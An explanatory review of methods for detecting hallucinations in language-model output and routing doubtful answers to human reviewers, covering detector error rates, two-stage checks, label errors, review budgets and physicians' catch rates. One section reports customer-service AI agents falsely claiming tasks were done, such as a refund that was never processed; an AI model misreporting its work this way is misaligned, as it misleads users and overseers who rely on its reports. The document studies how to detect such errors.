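|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sampled answers | Repeated use of the model that wrote the answer | Several more answers, plus the comparisons | Mistakes the model makes every time |
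| Source classifier | The answer and its source | Often a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor | Errors that are already in the source |
| LLM judge | A second language model, preferably with the source | One or more extra model calls | Errors the judge would make itself |
| Internal-state probe | The inside of the model, and labelled examples of its output | Very little after training | Kinds of error missing from the examples |

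Huang and Lane left sampling methods and probes out of their comparison because both need access to the model that wrote the answer. The error rates below are for source classifiers, judges and simple rules.

### False alarms on questions, offers and advice

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot that advises consumers in India. The conversations averaged about seven turns and four hallucinations. The researchers compared two source classifiers, LettuceDetect and HHEM 2.1, with their own detector, which uses an LLM judge. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages, for a conversation with four hallucinations.

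| Detector | Precision | Recall | False flags per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.31 | 0.97 | about 9 |
| HHEM 2.1 | 0.28 | 0.98 | about 10 |
| HalluDetect, using Llama 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.81 | about 3 |
| HalluDetect, using GPT-4o mini | 0.54 | 0.94 | about 3 |

The two classifiers find nearly every hallucination, but about seven in ten of their flags are wrong. Anaokar and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot's conversational style. Besides stating the law, it asks questions, offers to draft a complaint and makes common-sense remarks, such as that a doctor should have given the correct medicines. The classifiers check the chatbot's output against the legal documents it retrieved, so they mark an offer to draft a letter as unsupported even though it makes no claim about the law. Both classifiers were designed for single questions and answers, which contain much less of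 this kind of talk.

To deal with the problem, HalluDetect retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot did, so that a true statement is less likely to look unsupported, and summarises the conversation so far. The judge then lists every suspect passage and scores its severity from 1 to 5, and the system drops any passage scored below 4 from the list. In a reply about consumer courts in the state of Tripura, the judge gave the name and location of a state commission a 4, two phone numbers a 5 and a closing offer of further help a 1, so the system dropped only the offer.

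The severity score also allows HalluDetect to ignore small errors. A false statement with a severity of 3 is still a hallucination, but the system lets it through. That may be sensible if the harm is small, but the operator is then relying on the model's estimate of harm.

HalluDetect still makes some mistakes. It flagged an email address that the user had supplied earlier in the conversation, because the address wasn't in the legal documents. It also missed a wrong street address for an airline's office, which was written in the same fluent style as everything else. The whole process uses about 2.5 times as many tokens (the units in which models read and write text) as the chatbot.

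Precision would probably be lower for a more accurate chatbot, because it would make fewer errors but still ask questions and make offers that the classifiers could wrongly flag.

False alarms can also distort comparisons between models. The detector in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* uses rules to find three kinds of invented figures in financial summaries:

- amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion"
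- amounts without one, such as "3.3 billion"
- claims that imply a quantity, such as "revenue increased"

The rule for claims that imply a quantity looks for phrases that describe a trend or a state. It flagged 17.9% of the original model's summaries, compared with 13.3% for a version with extra training on financial text and arithmetic. But when the researchers read a sample of the original model's flagged summaries, most faithfully paraphrased sources that said something had increased or remained stable. The researchers estimated that the model's true error rate was near zero.

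### Rare errors in real peer reviews

The 1,161 peer reviews in *HalluPeer* are a harder test because only 20 of them contain hallucinations. Two experts found these by comparing the reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output. People wrote the reviews, so the errors are human mistakes about what a paper says. A detector might do better or worse on a model's mistakes.

| Detector | Hallucinated reviews found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
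|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 (34.0%) | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 (23.1%) | 6% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, which means training it further on examples of the task, raised its recall from 95% to 100% and lowered its false positive rate from 29.5% to 22.1%. The examples were reviews from a different conference, into which a language model had inserted errors. Changing the threshold can't improve both rates at once, so fine-tuning must have made the model better at telling the two kinds of review apart.

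The size of the improvement is less certain. Recall rose because the fine-tuned detector caught one more of the 20 hallucinated reviews, and with so few, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 83% to 100%. The fall in false alarms is much better supported, since the fine-tuned detector wrongly flagged 85 fewer reviews.

On a synthetic test set in which about half the reviews had an inserted error, a Qwen3-32B detector with the same fine-tuning had a precision of 87%, compared with 7% on the real reviews. Most of the difference is because errors were rarer in the real reviews. The false positive rate was also higher on the real reviews, at 22% compared with about 13% on the synthetic set (calculated from the published scores), but even at 13%, precision on the real reviews would have been only about 12%.

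A separate check suggests that the low precision isn't limited to these 1,161 reviews. The researchers ran a fine-tuned detector on 13,803 reviews and had experts examine 200 consecutive flags, of which 11 were genuine hallucinations. One review said that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it had used Phi-2, and another said that a method minimised a quantity when it maximised it. Some false alarms came from reviewers quoting exaggerated claims in the paper itself. Those claims did lack support, but the reviewers hadn't invented them.

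Detectors built for other kinds of text did badly on reviews. On the synthetic test set, HHEM 2.1, which was compared with LettuceDetect in the legal test, classified 51% of reviews correctly, where guessing would get about half right. Checking a review requires finding the relevant passage in a long technical paper and separating factual claims from opinions, and general-purpose classifiers have little training in either.

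### Two-stage detection

A detector that raises too many false alarms can still be useful if a more precise one checks its flags. In two-stage detection, a sensitive detector reads every output, and a second, often slower and more expensive, reads only the outputs that the first has flagged. An output stays flagged only if both detectors flag it:

combined recall = first detector's recall × share of its correct flags that the second keeps

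combined false positive rate = first detector's false positive rate × share of its false alarms that the second keeps

Neither share can exceed 1, so a second stage can reduce false alarms but can't raise recall, because it can't find anything that the first stage missed.

In the pipeline with 10,000 answers and 300 hallucinations, a sensitive first detector with 90% recall and a 20% false positive rate flags 270 hallucinated answers and 1,940 sound ones. If the second detector keeps 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false alarms, 243 hallucinated answers and 194 sound ones remain. Recall is 81%, about the same as for the single detector in the running example, but 56% of flags are correct instead of 20%, and people have 437 answers to read instead of 1,210. The second detector checks only 2,210 answers, so the operator can afford a more expensive one.

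The two shares have to be measured on outputs that the first detector flagged. The sound answers it flags by mistake often look suspicious, so the second detector may wrongly flag them too. Multiplying false positive rates from two separate benchmarks would therefore usually underestimate the combination's false positive rate.

Ren used two stages to measure how often models strayed from medical guidelines. Each model answered 2,989 questions, with the relevant guideline passages provided for each. Lynx-70B, a language model built to detect hallucinations, checked every answer. Ren reports its precision as 0.36 to 0.57, depending on which model and instructions produced the answers. GPT-5 then classified each flagged answer as a contradiction, an unsupported addition, an omission, a refusal or unclear. Only the first two counted as hallucinations.

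For the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 with its original instructions, GPT-5 found 51 contradictions and 28 unsupported additions among Lynx's flags. Another 63 were omissions and 27 were refusals. These false alarms, which the second stage removed, made up more than half of the flags and were unhelpful answers that didn't invent anything. For some other models and instructions, Ren's counts imply a precision well above 0.57, and as high as 0.93, so the stated range may not be reliable.

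Ren also looked for hallucinations that Lynx had missed. For each combination of model and instructions, GPT-5 checked 50 of the answers that Lynx had passed, and Ren scaled up the results to estimate the overall hallucination rate. The estimate rose from 2.6% to 19.1% for Gemma 4 with its original instructions, and from 1% to 96% for a much larger model that wrote long answers.

Ren rejects these higher estimates because GPT-5 counted medically sound details that were missing from the three passages supplied. That is a fair objection to the 96%, and samples of 50 are small. But details that the passages don't support also meet the study's own definition of unsupported additions. The lower figures include only what Lynx flagged, so they are better read as minimum rates, and the true rates could be considerably higher.

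vLLM's HaluGate puts a small model in each stage. The classifier that scores the answer's words finds suspect spans, and an entailment model then tests each span against the source. It drops the span if the source supports it, marks it as unverifiable if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, and treats a contradiction as the most serious result. On its own, the first classifier misses nearly half of hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false. vLLM reports no precision or recall for the two stages together. Even an entailment model that removed every false alarm would leave recall at little more than half, so the first stage is too insensitive for this design to catch most errors.

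HaluGate has another filter in front of both. It classifies the user's request and skips the check if the request doesn't call for facts, such as a request for a poem. vLLM says this saves a lot of computing when about a third of requests don't call for facts, and that the filter was right 96.4% of the time in validation. But if the filter misclassifies a factual question as a creative request, the answer isn't checked, so this filter can also lower recall.

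For peer reviews, *HalluPeer* suggests using the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B as a first screen and passing the 272 reviews it flagged to a person or a stronger model. The first screen flagged all 20 hallucinated reviews, so if Claude Opus 4.7 were the second stage and gave the same verdicts as before, it would still find 17 of them, with at most three false alarms. Claude would have to read only 272 reviews instead of 1,161, which would save money but wouldn't help it find the other three hallucinated reviews. To find those, a person would have to read the flagged reviews that Claude rejected.

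### Why scores don't carry over to other text

Huang and Lane combined six collections of labelled text into a benchmark of 6,461 examples covering summaries, translations, biographies, descriptions of data and two kinds of question answering. They measured detectors by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. The table shows how well four detectors picked out the hallucinated words in two sets of summaries and two sets of answers. The first two detectors were trained on examples from RAGTruth, one of the six collections.

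| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | RAGTruth answers | Mu-SHROOM answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth's own detector | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| PsiloQA | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

RAGTruth's detector scores 0.84 on summaries from its own collection but 0.32 on summaries from another. Huang and Lane attribute part of this drop to how common hallucinations were in the training data. Most RAGTruth summaries contain few or none, so the detector flags little wherever it is used. The PsiloQA detector flags far too much when hallucinations are rare, because 96% of its training examples contained them. In most live systems, a detector like this would send reviewers too many false alarms, even though it beat the two RAGTruth-trained detectors on the Mu-SHROOM answers.

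The collections also define hallucination differently. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov distinguish unsupported statements from false ones. This difference is one reason scores do not transfer, because a detector trained to compare an answer with a source may do badly on labels that record whether the answer is true. Some annotators also mark only the wrong word, while others mark the whole phrase around it. A detector trained on one group's labels learns that group's habits, which improve its score only when it is tested on the same group's labels.

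Prompted GPT-5-mini had the most even results across the six tasks. Its average F1 was 0.50, slightly below the 0.52 of RAGTruth's detector, whose scores varied much more. Having a model reason step by step before giving a verdict also helped. This raised the average F1 of the small model Qwen3-4B from 0.30 to 0.44, partly because it flagged far fewer passages in text without hallucinations. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and newer models may do better.

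An F1 score isn't enough to plan a review team. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has the same F1 as one with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9. The first would miss half the hallucinations, while the second would catch 90% of them, but half its flags would be false alarms. An operator needs to know both precision and recall, preferably measured on a sample of its own traffic.

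### Errors in the reference labels

A benchmark counts a detector as wrong whenever it disagrees with the human labels, but sometimes the labels are wrong. Huang and Lane examined the 10,066 spans that annotators had marked as hallucinated. GPT-5-mini had flagged at least part of 7,542 of them, or 75%. They then asked GPT-5.4 to explain the 2,524 that it had missed entirely:

- 64% were labelling errors
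- 14% were overgeneralisations
- 11% were unsupported details
- 7% attributed something to the wrong person or thing
- 3% were subjective language

If GPT-5.4 is right, about 1,600 of the missed spans weren't hallucinations. Leaving them out would raise the share of spans that GPT-5-mini found from 75% to about 89%.

There are good reasons to doubt that figure. No expert checked the classification, and Huang and Lane describe the percentages as approximate. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini come from the same developer, so they may well miss the same subtle errors, in which case GPT-5.4 would wrongly classify GPT-5-mini's misses as annotation errors. The check also covered only the misses. Some of the 7,542 spans that GPT-5-mini found may have been mislabelled too, and some of its apparent false alarms may have been hallucinations that the annotators overlooked. Experts would get a fairer estimate by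 rechecking a random sample of all the text, including passages that neither the annotators nor the detector had marked.

Even a small rate of labelling error can distort a detector's scores when hallucinations are rare. Suppose annotators label the 10,000 answers in the running example, overlook 60 of the 300 hallucinations and wrongly mark 2% of the 9,700 sound answers. They would label 434 answers as hallucinations, of which 240 really are and 194 are sound. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 300 real hallucinations, but its measured recall would be 55% (240 of 434) and its measured precision 80% (240 of 300). A reader could not tell from these scores that all the errors were in the labels.

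Labels can also favour one detector over another. Anaokar and colleagues say in one place that annotators used HalluDetect to flag hallucinations in the legal conversations, and in another that legal experts labelled the conversations and other researchers then compared the detectors with those labels. If the annotators did start from HalluDetect's flags, they would have been less likely to notice hallucinations it had missed. That would inflate its recall and cause some of the other detectors' correct flags to be counted as false alarms. It probably doesn't explain the whole difference in precision, since questions and polite offers clearly aren't hallucinations, but the exact size of HalluDetect's lead is uncertain.

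Labelling errors could change how detectors rank if they affect some detectors more than others. Huang and Lane expect little effect on rankings across the whole benchmark, but RAGTruth supplies about 41% of their examples, and two of the detectors they tested were trained on labels from the same annotators, including any consistent mistakes. Kim and colleagues' test of invented references also had a different winner when the definition of an error changed. An operator choosing between two detectors with similar scores should therefore read a sample of the cases on which they disagree, because the labels may be wrong in those cases.

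## Replayed data: what a limited number of reviews can catch

Precision and recall describe a detector at one threshold. A team that can read 720 outputs a day also needs to know how many errors it would find in the 720 most suspicious ones, and whether ranking by a different score would find more. Researchers can estimate this from old data without employing any reviewers:

1. Collect outputs that an answer key, a database or earlier human decisions have already shown to be right or wrong.
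2. Give each output a routing score, using only information that would have been available when the model produced it.
3. Sort the outputs from most to least suspicious.
4. Treat the top share, such as 20%, as reviewed, and count the errors in it.
5. Repeat for other budgets and other scores.

If all the scores rank the same outputs, none can do better just because its cases were easier. But no one reviews the outputs in a replay, so step 4 usually counts an error as caught if it falls within the share selected for review, whether or not a person would have noticed it.

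### Budget curves

A budget curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of outputs reviewed. Random selection gives a diagonal line, because reading 20% of outputs finds about 20% of the errors. A perfect score would rank every error above every correct output, so its curve would reach 100% once the budget equalled the base rate, which is 300 reviews in the pipeline with 10,000 answers and 300 hallucinations. The detector in that example gives one point on a curve, with 12.1% of outputs reviewed and 80% of hallucinations found.

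When errors outnumber the available reviews, even a perfect score can't find them all:

highest possible share caught = review budget ÷ base rate

If 30% of answers are wrong and people can read 20% of them, they can find at most two-thirds of the errors. Finding 45% of the errors is therefore much closer to the best possible result than it sounds. This maximum depends on the error rate, so the results of two scores tested on data with different error rates aren't directly comparable, even at the same review budget.

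Many studies summarise a ranking with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it measures the whole ranking, and a review team reads only the top of it.

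### Wrong answers that look confident

Routing by the model's own uncertainty can't find errors that the model makes with confidence. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how many such errors a review team would miss. Three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a benchmark built from company filings. A typical question requires finding two figures in a page of text and tables and calculating the change between them. A program marked an answer correct if it was within 2% of the answer key, allowing for differences in format such as 0.12 and 12%. Wang estimates that the program misgraded 4–6% of answers.

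Each model then answered each question eight more times. Wang counted an original answer as confident if all eight new answers agreed with it. Confident but wrong answers made up 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B, 14% from Gemma-2-9B and 5% from Llama-3.1-8B.

The table compares four ways of choosing which 20% of answers to review. The model's own verdict is its reply when asked whether its answer is true. The combined output score adds the probabilities that the model gave to its words. The two probes read the model's internal states, one before the model starts to answer and the other over the whole answer.

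| Model | Errors counted | Model's own verdict | Combined output score | Probe before the answer | Probe over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All | 37% | 38% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | Confidently wrong | 23% | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 36% | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Confidently wrong | 7% | 11% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | All | 32% | 38% | 39% | 44% |
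| Gemma-2-9B | Confidently wrong | 22% | 22% | 34% | 33% |

About 300 of every 1,000 Qwen answers are wrong. With 200 reviews, the probe over the answer finds about 135 of these errors and the model's own verdict finds about 111. Even a perfect score could find only 200, or 66% of the errors.

The output scores catch 7–25% of confidently wrong answers, and the probes catch 26–40%. Random selection would catch 20%, more than the output scores catch for Llama. The output scores select answers where Llama's output shows uncertainty. These include most of its errors, but reviewers don't see its confident answers.

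How much that matters depends on what users can see. Wang argues that confident errors are more dangerous because people can discount an answer that shows signs of doubt. But a customer doesn't see word probabilities or the eight repeated answers, and an answer that the model would change on a second attempt can read as smoothly as any other. If users see only the text, all the errors matter about equally. When they are counted equally, the probe has a clear lead for Qwen and Gemma but none for Llama.

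An operator would also have to train a probe for each task. When Wang trained probes on one of two sets of questions about company reports, FinQA and TAT-QA, and tested them on the other, the AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probes usually did worse than the output scores. Even a probe trained on a network with random weights reached an AUROC of 0.625, so probes partly pick up superficial features of the text.

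### False claims that a task is finished

A model that can take actions may report that it has done something when it hasn't. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In one example, an airline's AI agent tells a customer that it has processed a refund of $686, but the database has no record of it.

Advani studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a database to decide whether the agent completed its task. The agents failed 1,730 times. In 616 of these failures, the agent's closing message contained phrases such as "has been processed" and no admission of failure, so Advani labelled them false successes. A manual check of 200 labelled failures confirmed 91.5% of the labels.

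Advani trained a simple detector, a set of decision trees that scores each conversation from weighted counts of its words and word pairs. Reviewing the 10% of conversations with the highest scores would find 72% of false successes, and half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. The best LLM judge found 13% of false successes at the same flag rate.

Those two recall figures come from different mixes of conversations. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test set and about 45% of the judge's. At a 10% flag rate, even a perfect judge could have found only 22% of the false successes in its set. But the detector's lead doesn't seem to be an artefact of the base rate. If the judge's recall and false positive rates stayed the same on data with a 7% base rate, it would find about 16% of false successes at the same flag rate.

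The detector's 72% is probably too high for new tasks, though. Its recall at the three flag rates Advani reports (5%, 10% and 20%) implies an AUROC of at least about 0.91. That is closer to the 0.94 it reached when the training and test data shared tasks than to the 0.83 it reached on unseen tasks. The AUROC on unseen tasks is a safer basis for comparison, and the detector still leads on that measure, 0.83 to 0.64.

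The judges did badly because they took confident language as evidence of success. They scored agents that admitted failure as more suspicious than agents that falsely claimed to have finished. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help.

The detector relies heavily on the vocabulary of each business. When Advani trained a version on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC was about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new business raised this to 0.83. An organisation may not need a text detector for some of these claims, since it can check the system's records to see, for example, whether a refund exists. Advani recommends doing this when the stakes are high.

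### Ranking by earlier reviews

Reviewers' past decisions can show which kinds of output tend to be wrong. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to the treatment records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Researchers who compare cancer drugs need to know which line of therapy, or stage of treatment, each patient had reached. A switch to a different class of drug nearly always starts a new line. If a patient stops taking two drugs and later resumes them, the resumed treatment may start a new line or continue the old one, depending on why the treatment stopped.

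GPT-5-mini classified each change of treatment by whether it started a new line. Its classifications differed from clinicians' on 56 of 780 changes, or 7%. But a single mistake makes a patient's record wrong, and patients averaged nearly six changes each, so roughly three records in ten contained an error.

To choose which patients to review, the system groups similar changes and estimates how likely the model's decision on each one is to be wrong:

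probability of error = (decisions overturned + 4 × starting estimate) ÷ (decisions reviewed + 4)

Suppose clinicians have reviewed eight cases in which a patient resumed the same drugs, and decided that two of them started a new line. The system adds one imaginary case of each kind, so the estimated chance of a new line is 3 in 10. If the model outputs "new line", the starting estimate of error is therefore 70%. Suppose the model had output "new line" in four of the eight cases and clinicians overturned three of those decisions. The starting estimate counts as four reviews, so the new estimate is (3 + 4 × 0.7) ÷ (4 + 4), or 72.5%. As more reviews come in, the starting estimate has less influence.

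The system multiplies the probabilities that each of a patient's decisions is right, and sends clinicians the patients with the lowest products. The replay copied the clinicians' earlier verdicts into each reviewed record and continued until no more than 5% of all patients had an unreviewed record with an error. This took 63 reviews (46% of patients). Ranking by the model's stated confidence took 84 (62%), and random selection took 112 (82%). In simulations with samples of 100 patients, selecting only patients whose records contained errors took about 30 reviews.

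The model's confidence scores were a poor guide because the model gave 96% of its decisions at least 8 out of 10. Multiplying such similar scores mostly ranks patients by the length of their treatment history.

In practice, a team couldn't stop after reviewing 46% of patients, because it wouldn't know that the remaining error had reached 5%. It would have to rely on the system's own estimate, which typically fell to 5% after 56% of patients had been reviewed, when the actual error was about 2%. With an estimate based on the model's stated confidence, clinicians would have had to review 84% of patients. The reduction in reviews is still large, but it comes from one disease and one set of 136 patients. The sampled groups were all drawn from that set, so their agreement doesn't show that the method would work as well elsewhere.

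### Combining several signs of doubt

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, combine several weak signals into one routing score for content moderation. A model reads a post and a rule and replies with a single digit, which means no, yes, not enough evidence, or not covered by the rule. The system then collects three kinds of feature:

- the probabilities that the model gave to the possible digits, including the gap between the top two
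- the confidence that the model states when asked
- whether it chose one of the two inconclusive replies

A second, much simpler model, called a meta-model, learns from past decisions how to weight these features and outputs the probability that the moderation decision is correct. If that probability is below a threshold, the decision goes to a person. The inconclusive replies can also help determine who should see it. A post with missing evidence can go to a senior reviewer, and one that the rules don't cover can go to the people who write them.

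On a set of English texts, the meta-model raised the AUROC for GPT-4o mini's decisions from 0.84 for the best single signal to 0.93. On short videos in 12 languages, the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each of these video tests contained only 45 errors.

Bachar and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises cost on a separate set of labelled decisions. They set the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an error. With a perfect reviewer, the theoretical rule would therefore send a decision to a person only if it had more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Their formula works out as:

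cost = (missed errors × error cost) + (reviews × review cost) − (caught errors × error cost)

The last term shouldn't be there. A caught error already lowers the cost because it no longer counts as a missed one, so subtracting the saving again counts the same benefit twice. The double counting halves the break-even probability to 32% and makes review look much more profitable than it is.

For GPT-4o mini on the English texts, the paper reports a cost of $127 with no review, $132 with the best single signal and $38 with the meta-model. The published figures imply that the meta-model caught about 100 of 150 errors with 148 reviews. If we count each error once, the cost with the meta-model is about $123, so review saved about $4 instead of $89.

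The comparison between scores is more reliable. The best single signal took 331 reviews to catch about 103 errors, at a corrected cost of about $219. The meta-model caught nearly as many with fewer than half the reviews. That would help a team that has already decided to review, even though review barely pays for itself at these prices.

### Using a second model before a person

Some organisations send a difficult case to a slower, more expensive model before involving a person. This helps only if the second model can solve what the first one couldn't. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Reasoning Router*, tested the idea at the furniture retailer Wayfair, where a model checks whether a photograph can serve as a product's main image. The photograph must follow 11 rules, such as showing no people and making the product the main focus.

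The router chooses between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with step-by-step reasoning turned off, the same model with reasoning turned on, and a person. It learns from past cases to predict whether each version of the model will be right and whether both will fail. It sent 305 of the 1,405 test images to people. Both versions had failed on 50.8% of these, compared with 20.9% of all the test images.

More reasoning would not have helped with this group of 305, since the version without reasoning got 39.7% right and the version with reasoning got only 33.8%. Most of the difficulty came from subjective rules. Both versions got the "main focus" rule wrong on 17.4% of images, but they never both got a rule such as "no added text" wrong on the same image. Lyu and colleagues note that human reviewers sometimes disagree about the subjective cases too, so a clearer rule may help more than a better model.

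The router found many of the hard cases but was hardly better overall than a simpler method, which sent an image to a person when neither version reported high confidence. The simpler method was 82.0% accurate with people reviewing 20.0% of images, and the router was 82.8% accurate with 21.7% reviewed. The router got about 11 more images right with 24 more reviews, and the confidence intervals overlap. It had a clearer advantage in computation, saving 66% of the reasoning tokens compared with 55% for the simpler method.

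Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, studied how long reasoning takes, using models from mid-2025 and 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They first tried sending a person the questions on which a reasoning model had written the most, since long reasoning is often a sign that a question is hard for the model. Qwen3 235B got 2.8% of the questions wrong. Sending the 7.5% with the longest reasoning to a person cut the error rate on the rest to about 1%. The method didn't help with OpenAI's o3, and the Qwen3 result is based on only 14 errors.

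Zellinger and Thomson then put a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model, Qwen3. Llama estimated its own chance of being right and either answered the question, passed it to Qwen3 or sent it straight to a person. When Llama handled half the questions without Qwen3, average response time fell by 28% compared with Qwen3 alone. Llama took about 12 seconds per question and Qwen3 about 126, so a simple calculation predicts a 40% reduction. The actual reduction was smaller because the questions Llama passed to Qwen3 were harder than average and took Qwen3 longer, an effect Zellinger and Thomson call latency drag.

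The faster system also made more mistakes. Averaged over deferral rates from 0% to 20%, the error rate on questions the models answered rose from about 1% to 4%. To get back below Qwen3's own 2.8%, the system had to send 15–20% of questions to a person. The researchers assume that this person answers instantly. If the person took five minutes per question, deferring 15% of questions would add 45 seconds to the average response time, more than the 36 seconds saved.

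### Ranking by what a review would achieve

All the rankings so far put the outputs most likely to be wrong first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that this can waste reviews on errors a person can't fix. Suppose one answer very probably overstates what a study found, but the reviewer would need an hour to work out what it should say. Another is less likely to be wrong, but the reviewer could correct it in seconds by copying a number from a table. Reviewing the second answer may do more good. The theoretical routing rule leads to the same conclusion if we let the catch rate vary with the kind of error.

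Park and colleagues rank answers for review by multiplying the estimated probability of an error by how easy it would be to repair and how serious it would be, then dividing by the cost of the review. They compared this with ranking by probability alone on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half the answers were correct, and the researchers had planted errors in the other half. The budget allowed for reviewing 20% of the answers, or 144.

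| Ranking | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error only | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Probability, ease of repair and severity | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Best possible | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The two rankings nearly tie on the first measure because both used almost all of the 144 reviews on wrong answers. There were 360 wrong answers, so any ranking would have left at least 216 of them, or 60%, unreviewed. The rankings differ on the second measure because ranking by probability selected about 43 repairable errors and the other selected about 102.

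The repair result depends heavily on how the researchers built the test. They decided in advance that a planted wrong number is always repairable and an overstated claim never is. Their ranking also gave wrong numbers the highest score for ease of repair and overstated claims the lowest. The test therefore shows that a ranking can favour repairable errors if its scores identify them. No one tried to repair any errors, so the test can't show whether real reviewers would find the same ones easy to fix.

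A reviewer can also block a wrong answer without knowing the right one, but the repair measure doesn't count this. For an organisation that can withhold doubtful answers, the near-tie on unreviewed errors may matter more than the gap in repairs. Park and colleagues' ranking favoured easy repairs, so it left about 12 percentage points more of the total unreviewed when they weighted errors by severity. In the main run that they break down by error type, all 60 overstated claims went unread.

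### When reviewers make mistakes

Most of these replays treat the reviewer as always right. Lyu and colleagues count every image sent to a person as correct, and Oni and colleagues copy the clinician's verdict into every reviewed record. Wang and Advani count an error as caught if it falls in the share selected for review.

For Qwen3-8B on the financial questions, the probe sends 45% of errors to reviewers at a 20% review budget. If the reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, they catch only 31.5% of all errors. Out of 1,000 answers, about 206 would still be wrong after review, compared with 166 if the reviewers caught every error they saw.

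A lower catch rate doesn't change which score is best, provided it is the same for all of them. But different scores select different errors. With the model's own verdict, reviewers would see 37% of errors and, at a catch rate of 0.7, stop 26%. The probe would lose its advantage if reviewers caught fewer than about 58% of the errors it selects, which could happen if those errors are harder to notice. The probe does find more of the answers that Wang considers likely to get past a human reader, but many of them contain arithmetic mistakes, which a reviewer who repeats the calculation should catch.

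Zellinger and Thomson raise a similar concern about their own system. If the questions that are difficult for the model are also difficult for people, reviewers will have a higher error rate on the questions they receive than on questions in general. Zellinger and Thomson suggest choosing experts by testing them only on questions that are difficult for the model.

Reviewers' mistakes can also make a target impossible to meet. Early in the cancer study's random selection, about 31% of the records that clinicians hadn't yet reviewed contained an error. If a similar share of all records were wrong and reviewers missed 30% of the errors, about 9% of patients would still have a wrong record after a full review, so no ranking could bring the error down to 5%.

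## Controlled experiments: how well people catch errors in model output

The worked examples so far assume that reviewers catch 70% of the errors in what they review. Few experiments have tested this assumption on language-model output, and the two that yield a catch rate both put it below 40%.

### Physicians editing drafted replies

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area to each edit and "send" AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained false statements or harmful omissions. According to the PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, and only one of the 20 addressed all four.

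The catch rate was therefore about a third. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 physicians dealt insufficiently with each error, so between 25% and 35% fixed it. "Insufficiently" can include physicians who edited the draft but left the error in. Counting them as misses is right for a live system, because the patient receives the wrong information whether or not the physician made other edits.

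If reviewers catch a third of errors instead of 70%, the combined miss rate in the running example rises from 44% to 73%. If a released error does $100 of harm, the probability of error at which a $3 review pays for itself rises from 4.3% to 9%.

The sample is very small. Twenty physicians each reviewed four faulty drafts, giving 80 results. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 24% to 45%. The true uncertainty is larger, because four drafts can't represent all the mistakes a model makes. The physician who fixed all four errors may not have been unusually careful. If every physician had a one-in-three chance of fixing each draft, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one of the 20 fixed all four.

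In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. An organisation would have learned very little about how many errors its reviewers missed by asking them whether the drafts were safe.

People can catch errors much better in other kinds of draft. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That result may not apply to language-model replies, because a misheard word often looks odd on the page and errors were so common in those notes that reviewers had good reason to expect them. According to the same paper, omissions are particularly hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing.

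### People checking answers outside their expertise

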